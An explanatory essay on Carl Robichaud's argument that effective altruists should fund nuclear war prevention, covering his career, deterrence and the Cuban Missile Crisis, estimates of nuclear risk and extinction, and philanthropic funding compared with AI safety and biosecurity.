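# Carl Robichaud's case for effective altruist engagement with nuclear weapons risk

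## Who Carl Robichaud is and what the argument asks of effective altruists

Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear weapons policy program at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own grantmaking funds. Before that, he led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade. Since 2020 he has argued to effective altruists that preventing nuclear war deserves more of their money and working time.

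Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its members compare causes on three criteria: importance (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources already go to it) and tractability (how much extra resources would help). Neglectedness matters because returns diminish. The first million dollars spent on a problem can go to the best projects available, while the hundredth million usually goes to weaker ones. So the next dollar can do more good on a smaller problem that hardly anybody funds than on a terrible one that is already well funded. The criteria combine roughly by multiplication, so a cause that scores near zero on one of them does badly overall.

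Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, assessed nuclear war against all three criteria at a conference in London. Rohlfing (2021), in *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global*, argued that a major exchange could throw civilization off course (importance) and that funders had been leaving the field since the end of the Cold War (neglectedness). For tractability, she pointed out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and a few more could build them, whereas slowing climate change takes action by every state. An effective altruist would then assess other causes, such as engineered pandemics, by the same criteria and give to whichever cause ranked highest. This comparison is the hard step for Robichaud's case, because a problem can be important, neglected and tractable and still rank below another.

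### From Schell's classroom to Longview

As a student at Wesleyan University, Robichaud happened to take a course with Jonathan Schell, whose book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) treated nuclear war as a threat to the whole human future. In a late 2022 interview, Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, he recalled having assumed, like most people, that nuclear weapons no longer mattered much and that nobody could do anything about them. The course changed his mind. He also noticed that hardly anyone else was thinking about the problem, so he saw a chance for a consequential career. Effective altruists would later formalize similar reasoning. Robichaud now thinks Schell got some of the science wrong but was right that certain technologies put humanity's future at risk.

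He earned a master's degree at Princeton and worked on arms control and disarmament at the Global Security Institute. At the Century Foundation, a think tank, he wrote on nonproliferation and counterterrorism and ran a program on Afghanistan, according to the biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Carl Robichaud*. He worked at Carnegie Corporation of New York, since renamed the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, from 2008 until the summer of 2021. In an interview with the foundation, *Carl Robichaud* (2015), he was already saying that nuclear risks had risen while public awareness of them had fallen. He also described N Square, a new venture through which several funders hoped to bring inventors and entrepreneurs into the field.

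In October 2014, Robichaud spoke with Nick Beckstead, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy was investigating nuclear weapons policy, and its staff summarized his points in *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014). According to the summary, Robichaud said that each pair of states that deter one another with nuclear weapons carries some risk of war, so every new pair adds to the total. He thought the risk of nuclear war was greatest in South Asia.

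Most of the conversation was about what a new funder could usefully support. The field had strong researchers but weak advocates, partly because Carnegie, the MacArthur Foundation and the Stanton Foundation all declined to fund advocacy. Robichaud also saw room for much more funding for research on how new technologies, such as missile defenses, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles, might destabilize deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Policy research in other countries might bring larger returns, but he advised newcomers against starting there because outsiders find it hard to judge the politics. He also acknowledged that advocacy had limits. President Obama wanted fewer weapons on lower alert, but President Putin was firmly opposed, and no American campaign was going to change Putin's mind.

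Robichaud's emphasis has shifted since 2014. His notes from that year cover Iran, nuclear terrorism and securing nuclear material at length. In late 2022 he told the podcast Hear This Idea that these concerns, though important, had led the field to lose sight of the states with large arsenals. One or two North Korean weapons would be devastating, but a full exchange between the United States and Russia or China could threaten civilization. This ranking is much closer to how effective altruists rank dangers.

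Robichaud left Carnegie, his "dream job", to travel with his family for a year while advising Longview. MacArthur's decision to leave the field prompted Longview to start its nuclear program in December 2021, and Robichaud joined full time in September 2022 as one of two leaders. He is now program director, and he and Matthew Gentzel manage the fund described in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

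In one job after another, Robichaud has faced the question of how a funder can know whether any of this work succeeds. In a March 2023 oral history interview about his career, he emphasized that nuclear grants are hard to evaluate because they affect policy and security only indirectly, according to the summary attached to the Wilson Center's *Interview with Carl Robichaud* (2024), which a language model drafted and a staff member reviewed. He had explained the difficulty to Hear This Idea a few months earlier. A foundation can claim credit when something good begins, or when it speeds up a trend already heading the right way. But if the world is getting more dangerous, a good grant may only slow the decline, and a board that looks at the trend will still see things getting worse. Effective altruists like to compare options by their measured results, and nuclear grants may produce little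 that can be measured.

### Talks, interviews and other people's texts

Robichaud made the case most fully in a talk at the virtual EA Global conference in 2020, while he was still at Carnegie. The organizers of EA Global, the movement's main conference series, published a lightly edited transcript. At EA Global London in 2021, he took questions alongside Rohlfing after her talk. The two agree on much, but it was Rohlfing who called for replacing deterrence with a wholly new security system. Robichaud said he broadly agreed, then added that much of what is needed has nothing to do with the weapons and consists of ways for rival states to settle disputes before they become crises. At EA Global DC in 2022, he chaired the panel *Nuclear risk*, where Rohlfing, Emma Belcher and Christine Parthemore discussed which policy measures looked promising and how effective altruists could help.

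After that he spoke mostly on podcasts. The Hear This Idea interview, hosted by a Longview colleague, deals most directly with philanthropy. In the summer of 2023 he appeared on the general-interest show Within Reason, in *#38 Carl Robichaud* (2023), and then discussed the film *Oppenheimer* with a former Longview consultant. Garrison Lovely (2023) described that conversation in *Podcast on Oppenheimer and Nuclear Security with Carl Robichaud*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for the Clearer Thinking podcast in *The alternate histories and possible futures of nuclear weapons (with Carl Robichaud)* (2024). *Carl Robichaud on Preventing Nuclear War*, an episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, covers topics including whether people have overestimated nuclear risk and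 whether the weapons keep the peace. In his Forum profile, *Carl Robichaud*, he offers to put members in touch with the established nuclear security community.

Two of the best-known Forum posts about Robichaud's work are by other people. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, by a Longview colleague, announced the program in early 2022. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, made the most pointed appeal for money for the program in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* (2024). The comparisons in that post between nuclear work and other effective altruist causes are Todd's own.

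### The argument of 2020

Robichaud's *Facing the risk of nuclear war in the 21st century* begins with the Cuban Missile Crisis and ends with a four-part case for philanthropy.

1. **High consequence.** A nuclear war would bring death and suffering without precedent. Robichaud called it an important question whether such a war could also finish humanity off, but thought it bad enough either way.
2. **A tangible threat.** The weapons exist, and policymakers already accept that they matter, even if they misjudge how risky the present arrangements are. He found it harder to make that case for climate change, advanced AI or biotechnology.
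3. **Neglect by philanthropy.** Donors worldwide gave less than $50 million a year to all nuclear weapons issues. Governments spend vastly more, but mainly on the weapons and the systems that support them.
4. **Few decision-makers.** Changing the views of a few dozen people in key positions could have an outsized effect. In the United States he counted the president, the defense secretary, some senior advisers and military chiefs, and a few members of Congress.

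Three of these four points match effective altruism's tests fairly well. Consequence corresponds to importance, neglect to neglectedness, and the small number of decision-makers to tractability. The fourth, the tangibility of the threat, has no matching test. It helps tractability a little, since officials who already believe in a danger are easier to advise. It also means donors don't have to trust a forecast about technology that nobody has built yet. This point has probably weakened the most over time, because officials no longer need much persuading that advanced AI is a serious matter.

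The argument depends most on its fourth part, which is also its weakest. A few dozen people is a small audience, but most of the world's nuclear decision-makers live in countries where an American foundation has little access and even less influence, as Robichaud told Open Philanthropy in 2014. In his 2020 talk, he said he might be overestimating tractability because the bureaucracy had largely frustrated the sensible plans Obama brought to office, eight other nuclear states "get a vote", and no constituency was pushing for reform.

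Robichaud wanted donors to support people who could have modest proposals ready when circumstances changed. One of his examples was a pledge of no first use, meaning a state would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. Another was a joint promise not to launch cyberattacks on command and control, the people and machines through which a state detects attacks and orders nuclear use. The third was an extension of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces. That treaty expired in February 2026, so pursuing this idea now requires a new agreement.

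Answering questions after Rohlfing's talk in London the following year, Robichaud described a loop in which the public hears nothing about nuclear risk, civil society loses influence, politicians see no reason to act, funders leave and talented people go elsewhere. He said breaking it would take "modest and patient philanthropy", which pays for people and ideas without requiring a clear link between the grant and the goal. He compared this to AI safety, where donors had backed researchers before anyone knew what the answers would look like. The comparison is a shrewd one to offer effective altruists, but it shows only that patient funding can be reasonable, not that nuclear work should receive it.

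Robichaud ended his 2020 talk by asking people early in their careers to consider nuclear security. He said the field is less crowded than some alternatives, so a newcomer can have a large impact early on while building career capital, the skills and contacts that help in later jobs. He also promised interesting and meaningful work. But a field can be uncrowded because it has few jobs. Rohlfing told the London audience that young people were leaving because they saw no career ladder, and by 2024 Todd was warning that people with decades of experience would be unable to find work in the field. The advice to join therefore depends on the appeal for money, because without new funding many of those who followed it would not find jobs in the field. Longview's fund now combines the two by paying to prepare technically trained people for the government posts where officials make nuclear policy.

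The main rival view is that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but the next dollar should still go to AI safety or biosecurity. Its supporters think that advanced AI and engineered pandemics are more likely to end humanity or ruin its long-term future. They also note, as David Manheim did in a 2023 Forum discussion, *Nuclear safety/security*, that the world has some seventy years' experience of living with nuclear weapons and far less with the newer technologies. Todd asked readers to support Robichaud's fund but was unsure that it was a better use of money than either alternative. Robichaud himself told Hear This Idea that the range of possible harm is much wider for AI than for nuclear war, which makes AI "more concerning in some ways".

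## How likely and how bad nuclear war would be

Robichaud argues that states prevent nuclear war by deliberately running some risk of it, and that they will run that risk in every serious crisis as long as they depend on nuclear weapons. He does not claim that nuclear war is likely in any particular year.

### How deterrence works by raising risk

A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe, because the attacker would probably suffer the same in return. But a leader can believably let a crisis grow more dangerous and wait for the other side to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to two people handcuffed together near the edge of a cliff, each dancing closer to the edge because whoever gives in first loses. The comparison came up in Robichaud's interview with Hear This Idea.

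In his 2020 talk, Robichaud said that a US president would be lucky to have 18 minutes to decide on nuclear use after sensors first detected a launch. The president's information might be wrong, and people under that kind of stress decide badly. Leaders who are losing a war may also gamble on escalation to redeem themselves, since psychologists have found that people often take risks when facing a loss. Robichaud said that high-stakes decision-making under duress "is not a bug in the system; it is the system." Better equipment would help a little, but the danger can't be fully removed because deterrence depends on crises being frightening.

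Defenders of deterrence reply that fear of nuclear war has kept the peace. Robichaud presented their argument on Clearer Thinking, saying that nuclear weapons may have prevented another war like the Second World War, which killed about 40 million people by the estimate he used. He accepts that leaders become more cautious when they face annihilation. But they also miscalculate, and a nuclear force has to fire whenever its leaders order it to and never otherwise, even while an enemy is trying to destroy it. Nobody can show whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought a major war without nuclear weapons, so the number of lives the weapons may have saved is as uncertain as the number they put at risk.

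### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Robichaud's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which began when American analysts discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers wanted airstrikes or an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. For decades, people credited the peaceful outcome to calm decision-making.

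The Soviet archives, which opened after the Cold War, made the Cuban Missile Crisis look much worse. American intelligence was right that the medium-range missiles were not yet ready, but it did not know that 158 Soviet warheads were already in Cuba, 90 to 100 of them available for use. They included warheads for short-range rockets and cruise missiles positioned to hit the US base at Guantanamo Bay or any invading force landing on the beaches.

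The blockade also posed a hidden danger, because Soviet submarines near the line each carried a nuclear torpedo and American destroyers dropped depth charges to force them to the surface. In Robichaud's 2020 account, the captain of one submarine, the B-59, had lost contact with the surface, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to use the torpedo. The political officer agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused.

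The Arkhipov story is less well supported than the story about the warheads. In 2022 Robichaud told Hear This Idea that the archival evidence was strong on some points, but that he was unsure about the Arkhipov story because he thought it relied on participants' own recollections. He added that people have reasons to exaggerate or play down a near miss. He had told the story without that caution in the 2020 talk. His argument doesn't depend on it, since the warheads alone show that Kennedy's advisers recommended an invasion based on badly mistaken information. The warheads are weaker evidence of how likely nuclear war was, because Kennedy did not invade.

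Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, which Robichaud finds plausible. On Clearer Thinking, Robichaud cited estimates that an American-Soviet exchange in about 1963 would have killed 300 to 500 million people in the first couple of days. A one-in-three chance of that comes to at least 100 million expected deaths from a single crisis, whereas all the nuclear weapons ever used have killed fewer than a million people. This calculation is only right if any nuclear use would have grown into a full exchange, and Robichaud doubts that it always would. He suspects that if history ran again many times, the most common result would be one small use somewhere, such as a battlefield strike or a warning shot. If so, the world has been lucky to avoid not only a catastrophe but also the small use he thinks is more typical.

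### Cyberattacks, precise weapons and AI

In 2020, Robichaud named three developments that were making deterrence harder to manage, one of which was cyber intrusion. The United States, Russia and China regularly break into one another's supposedly secure networks, so in a crisis a leader would have to assume that some key system might be compromised. Keeping nuclear systems off the internet does not solve this, because attackers could still get in through the chip supply or through technicians who have access.

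He also worried about accurate missiles combined with better surveillance. During the Cold War only nuclear weapons could threaten a nuclear arsenal, but precise conventional weapons can now do so too. Countries with smaller forces, such as China and North Korea, fear losing them in a first strike. Robichaud thinks this fear, along with worry about American missile defenses, helps explain why China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads to about 400 by 2022. Chinese planners have to prepare for what the United States could do, whether or not Washington intends a first strike.

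The third was AI, which Robichaud expected to spread into early warning and decision-making. He feared that a government might even give AI the authority to launch, so that enemies would know no frightened leader could call off the retaliation.

The first part of that prediction has largely come true. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, brought together more than 60 people from the AI, nuclear and national security fields. Participants noted that AI was already used in parts of nuclear command and control, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Fully automated launch authority was still only the extreme end of the range of possible uses. Participants thought AI in weapons research might be less risky, while AI that advises commanders could be extremely dangerous. AI could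 help analysts interpret surveillance data, but using it to process early-warning data might also produce a false alarm. Robichaud made a similar point in 2022, adding that AI works less well where training data is scarce, as it is for real nuclear attacks.

One panelist argued, in line with Robichaud's argument, that slow human channels can calm a crisis because they give diplomats time to talk and leaders time to reconsider. AI could therefore do harm by speeding up everything that comes before a launch decision, even if it had no role in the decision itself.

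A separate danger is that AI might help one country destroy another's ability to retaliate, and that ability is what makes a first strike suicidal. In a November 2025 discussion with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described three ways this might happen: finding and destroying every weapon at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or building missile defenses good enough to stop any weapons that survive.

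They doubt that AI will open any of these routes reliably. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are very quiet and have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would ruin a first strike. Trucks carrying missiles can hide in tunnels or among decoys, and decoys also cost less than the interceptors that missile defenses need. They thought a cyberattack on command networks was the most plausible route. But an attacker could not rehearse it on the real target without risking war, and some states have arrangements to retaliate even if their leaders are cut off, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. So automated retaliation, which Robichaud found terrifying, may also make a first strike less tempting.

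Their arguments about the ocean and the impossibility of rehearsing should hold up fairly well as AI improves. Their cyber argument is more vulnerable to the progress made since they spoke. They also accepted that temporary windows of vulnerability could open if AI advanced faster than states could adapt.

80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) argues that even if deterrence survives, AI could make it more dangerous by encouraging arms races, riskier nuclear postures and shorter response times. A country might not know how much AI had improved a rival's intelligence gathering, and would have to plan for the worst. This supports Robichaud's 2020 warning, although the danger comes more from governments' fear of a perfect first strike than from such a strike itself.

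### Low each year, high over a century

Robichaud's statements about the odds seem to conflict. In 2020 he said that complex systems that depend on human judgment under time pressure are "destined to fail" given enough time. In late 2022 he said that the risk of nuclear war was low because people had managed the technology well. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war for 77 years, and only nine states had them.

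Both can be true. A risk of 0.5% a year is easy to overlook, but if it never changes, the chance of disaster reaches 50% after about 138 years and keeps rising toward 100%. If good management halved the annual risk every decade, the total risk over all future time would stay below 10%. So "destined to fail" is right only if the annual risk stops falling. In 2020 Robichaud called the risk "essentially irreducible" while nuclear weapons remained central to national security, which is hard to reconcile with his later view that good management deserves credit.

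In 2022, Robichaud thought accidental nuclear use out of the blue in peacetime was very unlikely. He thought the risk would be greater in a conventional war between NATO and Russia, or between the United States and China, because each side would begin by attacking the other's radars, satellites and communications. Most of the risk then comes from the chance of such a war multiplied by the chance that it turns nuclear. This is why he told Hear This Idea that the best way to prevent nuclear war is to prevent war between great powers.

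In London in 2021, Rohlfing put a number on the danger. She gave about a 0.5% chance each year of an exchange with severe and lasting global consequences, and said this came to 40% over the remaining 79 years of the century. Simply adding 0.5% for each year does give 39.5%, but the correct method is to multiply the chances of getting through each year:

1 − 0.995⁷⁹ ≈ 0.33

So her estimate implies about 33%. That is still alarming, but the 0.5% was a personal judgment, which she called conservative, and she gave no derivation. It is also hard to reconcile with her statement, in answer to another question, that the annual risk was now at least as high as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. If Kennedy was even roughly right, the risk in that one crisis was more than 60 times her yearly figure.

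As a rough comparison, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 29% chance in January 2024 of a nuclear detonation in war before 2050, or about 1.3% a year. Rohlfing's figure is consistent with theirs only if more than a third of first uses would grow into global catastrophes.

### How many people would die

Rohlfing told the same audience that a major exchange could kill tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of people within minutes to days. Many more could die afterward. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. She cited a study projecting that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons would threaten more than 2 billion people with famine. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere and how far temperatures would fall. She said nobody had seriously studied what would happen if power,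 water, trade and government all failed together.

Robichaud said at that event that a crisis today could have worse consequences than the one in 1962, because there are now more weapons with more explosive power. His other statements make this doubtful. He later put immediate deaths from a war in the early 1960s at 300 to 500 million, which is at least as high as Rohlfing's range for today. He has also said that the world had about five times as many weapons at the height of the Cold War as it has now.

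For effective altruists, the important question is whether humanity could recover from a nuclear war or whether the war would be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Robichaud left this open in 2020. Two years later he told Hear This Idea that nuclear war would be terrible "but probably would not threaten all of humanity". He attributed AI's wider range of possible harm to the lack of consensus on how large the risk was, how soon it would come or whether it existed at all. He saw engineered pandemics as a grave threat and a close parallel to the nuclear one. Biotechnology has peaceful and harmful uses, it needs both technical and political safeguards, and using it to cause enormous harm gets easier each year.

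The uncertainty about AI matters because the range of outcomes includes human extinction, not because the range is wide. Even a small chance of extinction matters a great deal to anyone who counts future generations. But Robichaud overstates the contrast with nuclear war. His "pretty clear error bars" apply much better to the immediate deaths than to the collapse that might follow, which Rohlfing thinks nobody understands.

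### The case that extinction is nearly impossible

Vasco Grilo, who writes about how effective altruists should rank their causes, has argued that nuclear war has almost no chance of killing everyone. He reaches this conclusion by multiplying three numbers.

1. The chance of a nuclear detonation in war is 1.31% a year, from the Metaculus forecast.
2. If that happens, there is a 4.22% chance that the world will no longer produce enough food. This comes from a simulation of how many weapons explode, how many hit cities and how much soot rises.
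3. If food runs short, the chance of extinction is one in a million.

Together these give 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Grilo then used the death tolls of past wars to estimate a chance of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year that any war would end humanity. The geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) is 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one chance in 170 billion each year.

The reasoning behind such a small number is fairly persuasive. Extinction would require even the best-placed people on Earth to die, and survivors would be scattered across islands and continents that nobody had attacked. In the nuclear winter models Grilo used, Australia's production of major crops rises in the second year. By another estimate, the largest area that any country could destroy in a first strike is smaller than Portugal.

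The number itself is much less reliable. Its weakest input is the one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which Grilo took from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One critic pointed out that this is the risk in an ordinary year, not in a year of worldwide famine. Grilo answered that humans would be as vulnerable as an ordinary mammal only once food had run short, but this is an analogy, not a measurement. Luke Oman, a nuclear winter researcher, guessed the risk was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, though for a war that produced much more soot.

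Grilo combines the two estimates with a geometric mean, which gives a very low estimate a great deal of influence. Someone deciding where to give money should normally use a plain average of the probabilities, which makes the answer about 47 times higher. With Oman's upper guess as well, it becomes about 1 in 36 million a year.

Even that may be too confident, because most of the danger could lie in something the model leaves out. Before 2008, bankers' models made the collapse of mortgage securities look almost impossible. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median risk of nuclear extinction equivalent to about 1 in 280,000 a year. Grilo replied that for them to be right, the model would have to be missing more than 99.999% of the risk. It could be missing that much, because it puts the risk at only one in 170 billion, and almost any mistake in it could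 be larger than that.

Grilo concludes that AI is about 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction in a given year. This ratio is not very reliable, because Grilo estimated the two risks differently. For AI, Grilo started from the same typical lifespan of a mammal species and raised the resulting risk tenfold by judgment, to 1 in 100,000 a year. The nuclear estimate instead multiplied together a chain of small probabilities. The ranking is more reliable than the ratio. The philosopher Toby Ord also ranked AI higher, putting its existential risk at about a hundred times that of nuclear war, even though his estimate for nuclear war was far higher than Grilo's estimate of extinction.

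### Harm that falls short of extinction

Some of Grilo's critics accept that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but think most of the long-term danger lies in its other effects. A war that wrecked NATO and Russia could end decades of international cooperation and release hidden stocks of biological weapons. It could also determine who is left to develop powerful AI, and if that were a dictatorship, its values might become permanent. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has suggested that the values of the civilization that recovers could matter more than the chance of extinction.

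Grilo acknowledged that this could change the conclusion and called for more research on it. But if the worry is permanent dictatorship or badly governed AI, working on those problems directly will probably achieve more than trying to prevent one of the many events that could lead to them. The critic who emphasized these indirect harms most broadly agreed, and would have given nuclear work less than 1% of what went to AI. The indirect harms make nuclear war a larger concern for the long-term future, but nobody has yet shown that they make it a larger concern than AI.

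Robichaud's reply, that nuclear war would be bad enough without extinction, does not depend on any of this. In 2020 he also described preventing nuclear war as a way to buy time to solve other problems. If the chance of war is 0.5% a year, Rohlfing's figure, and a war would kill 300 million people, the expected toll is 1.5 million deaths a year, not counting famine. That is reason enough for someone who cares mainly about people alive now to take the danger seriously, but someone who cares mainly about future generations would also need the indirect argument, which nobody has yet quantified convincingly.

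## How neglected nuclear risk is beside AI and biosecurity

The case for nuclear work relies heavily on how little money the field gets. In 2020 Robichaud compared the field's philanthropic funding, $50 million a year or less, with the $10 billion Jeff Bezos had just pledged for climate change. That pledge would have covered nuclear philanthropy for 200 years.

In late 2022 Robichaud told Hear This Idea that climate philanthropy came to about $10 billion a year, "20 times as much money" as nuclear work received. The correct figure is 200 times, so he understated the gap by a factor of ten. But he had also called climate change relatively well funded, so the comparison shows little about whether nuclear work is short of money compared with AI safety or biosecurity, where an effective altruist would otherwise give.

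Governments spend far more than donors do. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their weapons in 2025, according to Sharing4Good's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. Robichaud does not count this as money for preventing war, though he acknowledges that some people do, because a deterrent has to be credible to work. Others find this argument circular, because without nuclear weapons there would be no nuclear war to prevent.

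Governments also pay to keep nuclear weapons from more countries and from terrorists. Robichaud thinks this money is well spent but does little about his main concern, war between states with large arsenals. He told Hear This Idea that large parts of the field still work on proliferation and terrorism, so philanthropic spending on the risk of such a war must have been well below $50 million.

### MacArthur leaves and FTX collapses

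The MacArthur Foundation was the field's largest funder, but estimates of its share vary. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* cites two estimates, 54% of $51.9 million in 2018 (about $28 million) and 45% of an $81 million field (about $36 million). Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, gives a much lower figure, based on data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations. She found that MacArthur averaged about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, out of roughly $47 million.

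The estimates differ partly because totals jump from year to year. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a prediction market question, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, from the Funders Group's map of grants. An average over several years is therefore a better guide than any single year. Subtracting MacArthur's $15 million from $47 million leaves $32 million, the amount Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the donor-advice nonprofit Founders Pledge, told 80,000 Hours to expect. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* rounds it to $30 million. On Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page, Longview claims that MacArthur's exit cut the field's funding in half. That fits 2018, but measured against the longer average, the loss is about a third.

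MacArthur's funding also took longer to end than some accounts suggest. Longview dates the decision to withdraw to 2020. According to Toma, MacArthur announced its departure in June 2021 and promised a final $30 million over three years. The last grants had gone out by May 2023, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Strategy* page.

Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after that, because Longview planned to give about $10 million. Longview had set no fixed budget but thought it could give up to $10 million at first, and more if it found strong enough opportunities. It began with $1.6 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank.

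The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was going to supply about $10 million a year, according to Benjamin Todd's 2024 appeal (also published as *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*). FTX collapsed in November 2022, two months after Robichaud joined Longview full time. In December, Longview amended its announcement to say the budget was still to be determined while it looked for new funders.

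Open Philanthropy had already recommended $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's grantmaking (*Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*). It raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity rather than replacing the FTX money. Longview had only about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear policy in 2023, and less than $1 million on hand when Todd wrote in May 2024. Toma's $5 million gap was by then closer to $15 million. Todd hoped a group of smaller donors would give Robichaud and Gentzel $3 million a year or more to fund the best of the work MacArthur had stopped supporting.

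### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Some money has since returned. In April 2025 the Andrew Carnegie Foundation launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. The consortium would distribute the money over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and not all of it is new, since Carnegie was already a major funder.

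The first open call drew nearly 500 applications. The consortium gave $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy puts the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. This is the best evidence that the field could use more money, though the funders who judged the proposals promising also want more donors to join them. It also doesn't show that the unfunded projects would have reduced the risk of war.

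Longview helped pay for ten of the 12 projects. But the list of awards in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) shows that Carnegie paid about $3 million of the $5.44 million. All the other members and partners together paid about $2.5 million. The consortium invited a second round of applications in April 2026.

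### Totals for 2025 and 2026

AI safety funding has grown a great deal since Todd's appeal. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports its totals for AI safety and biosecurity in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what each major AI safety funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table below shows the sums of those figures.

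| Money counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Coefficient Giving alone | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| AI safety, all funders in the bulletin | no total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion expected |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving alone | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million in part of the year |
| Nuclear risk, all philanthropy | about $30 million, estimated | no newer total | no total |

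The AI figures are rough. Money that one funder gives through another sometimes appears twice in the bulletin. The 2026 total includes $350 million for Longview, which the compiler estimated by doubling its giving in the first half of the year. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose program covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI safety.

The nuclear figure is even less reliable, because it is projected from data that end around 2021. Carnegie's January 2026 grants and its partners' share of the consortium round add up to about $10.7 million, which is only a minimum for that year's total. If annual nuclear funding is still near $30 million, AI safety received about 18 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear risk in 2025 and will receive about 60 times as much in 2026.

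Carnegie describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security and has given the field about $180 million since 1983. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. Longview, Robichaud's employer, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the bulletin, but cannot have contributed more than $2.5 million to the nuclear consortium's first round.

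Biosecurity is harder to compare because its definition varies. Broadly defined to include vaccine development and disease surveillance, it probably attracts around $1 billion a year in philanthropy, mostly from large health foundations. Much less goes to preventing pandemics that could wreck civilization. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants are closer to that narrower purpose. In 2024 they totaled about as much as the whole nuclear field received, and by 2025 they had doubled. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also focuses on catastrophic risks, added only two or three million dollars in 2025, judging by the 7% share in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. On the narrow definition, nuclear risk was only moderately more neglected than biosecurity in 2025, though the gap has widened since.

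### What Robichaud claims and what Todd claims

Robichaud has made a more limited claim than his supporters sometimes do. In the 2020 talk and the 2022 interview, he compared nuclear funding only with climate funding. When Hear This Idea asked him how nuclear work differed from AI safety and biosecurity, he discussed the technologies and their risks but did not say which field had less money. He was glad donors supported pandemic prevention and wished governments would spend more on it.

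Todd argued in 2024 that nuclear security was more neglected than AI safety or biosecurity, at least in philanthropy. He wrote that AI safety, catastrophic biological risks and factory farming each received hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure was about right for AI safety but too high for catastrophic biological risks, unless he was counting much of the broader health funding. When he included government spending, he thought nuclear risk was about as neglected as biological risk.

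Todd also suspected that good opportunities remained because almost nobody had chosen nuclear grants using effective altruist methods. Vasco Grilo, who had made the very low extinction estimate, replied that Todd himself had estimated that choosing interventions well was only three to ten times better than picking at random. Grilo wanted donors to estimate directly how much good the best nuclear projects do per dollar. Todd agreed that such estimates help, but thought assessing a whole cause was more robust, especially for someone choosing a career or building a grantmaking program over several years.

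Suppose each doubling of a field's funding removes the same share of its risk, and that this share is equal for nuclear work and AI safety. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already spent on it. With 60 times as much private money going to AI safety in 2026, the next dollar would do more good in nuclear work unless AI risk were more than 60 times as large.

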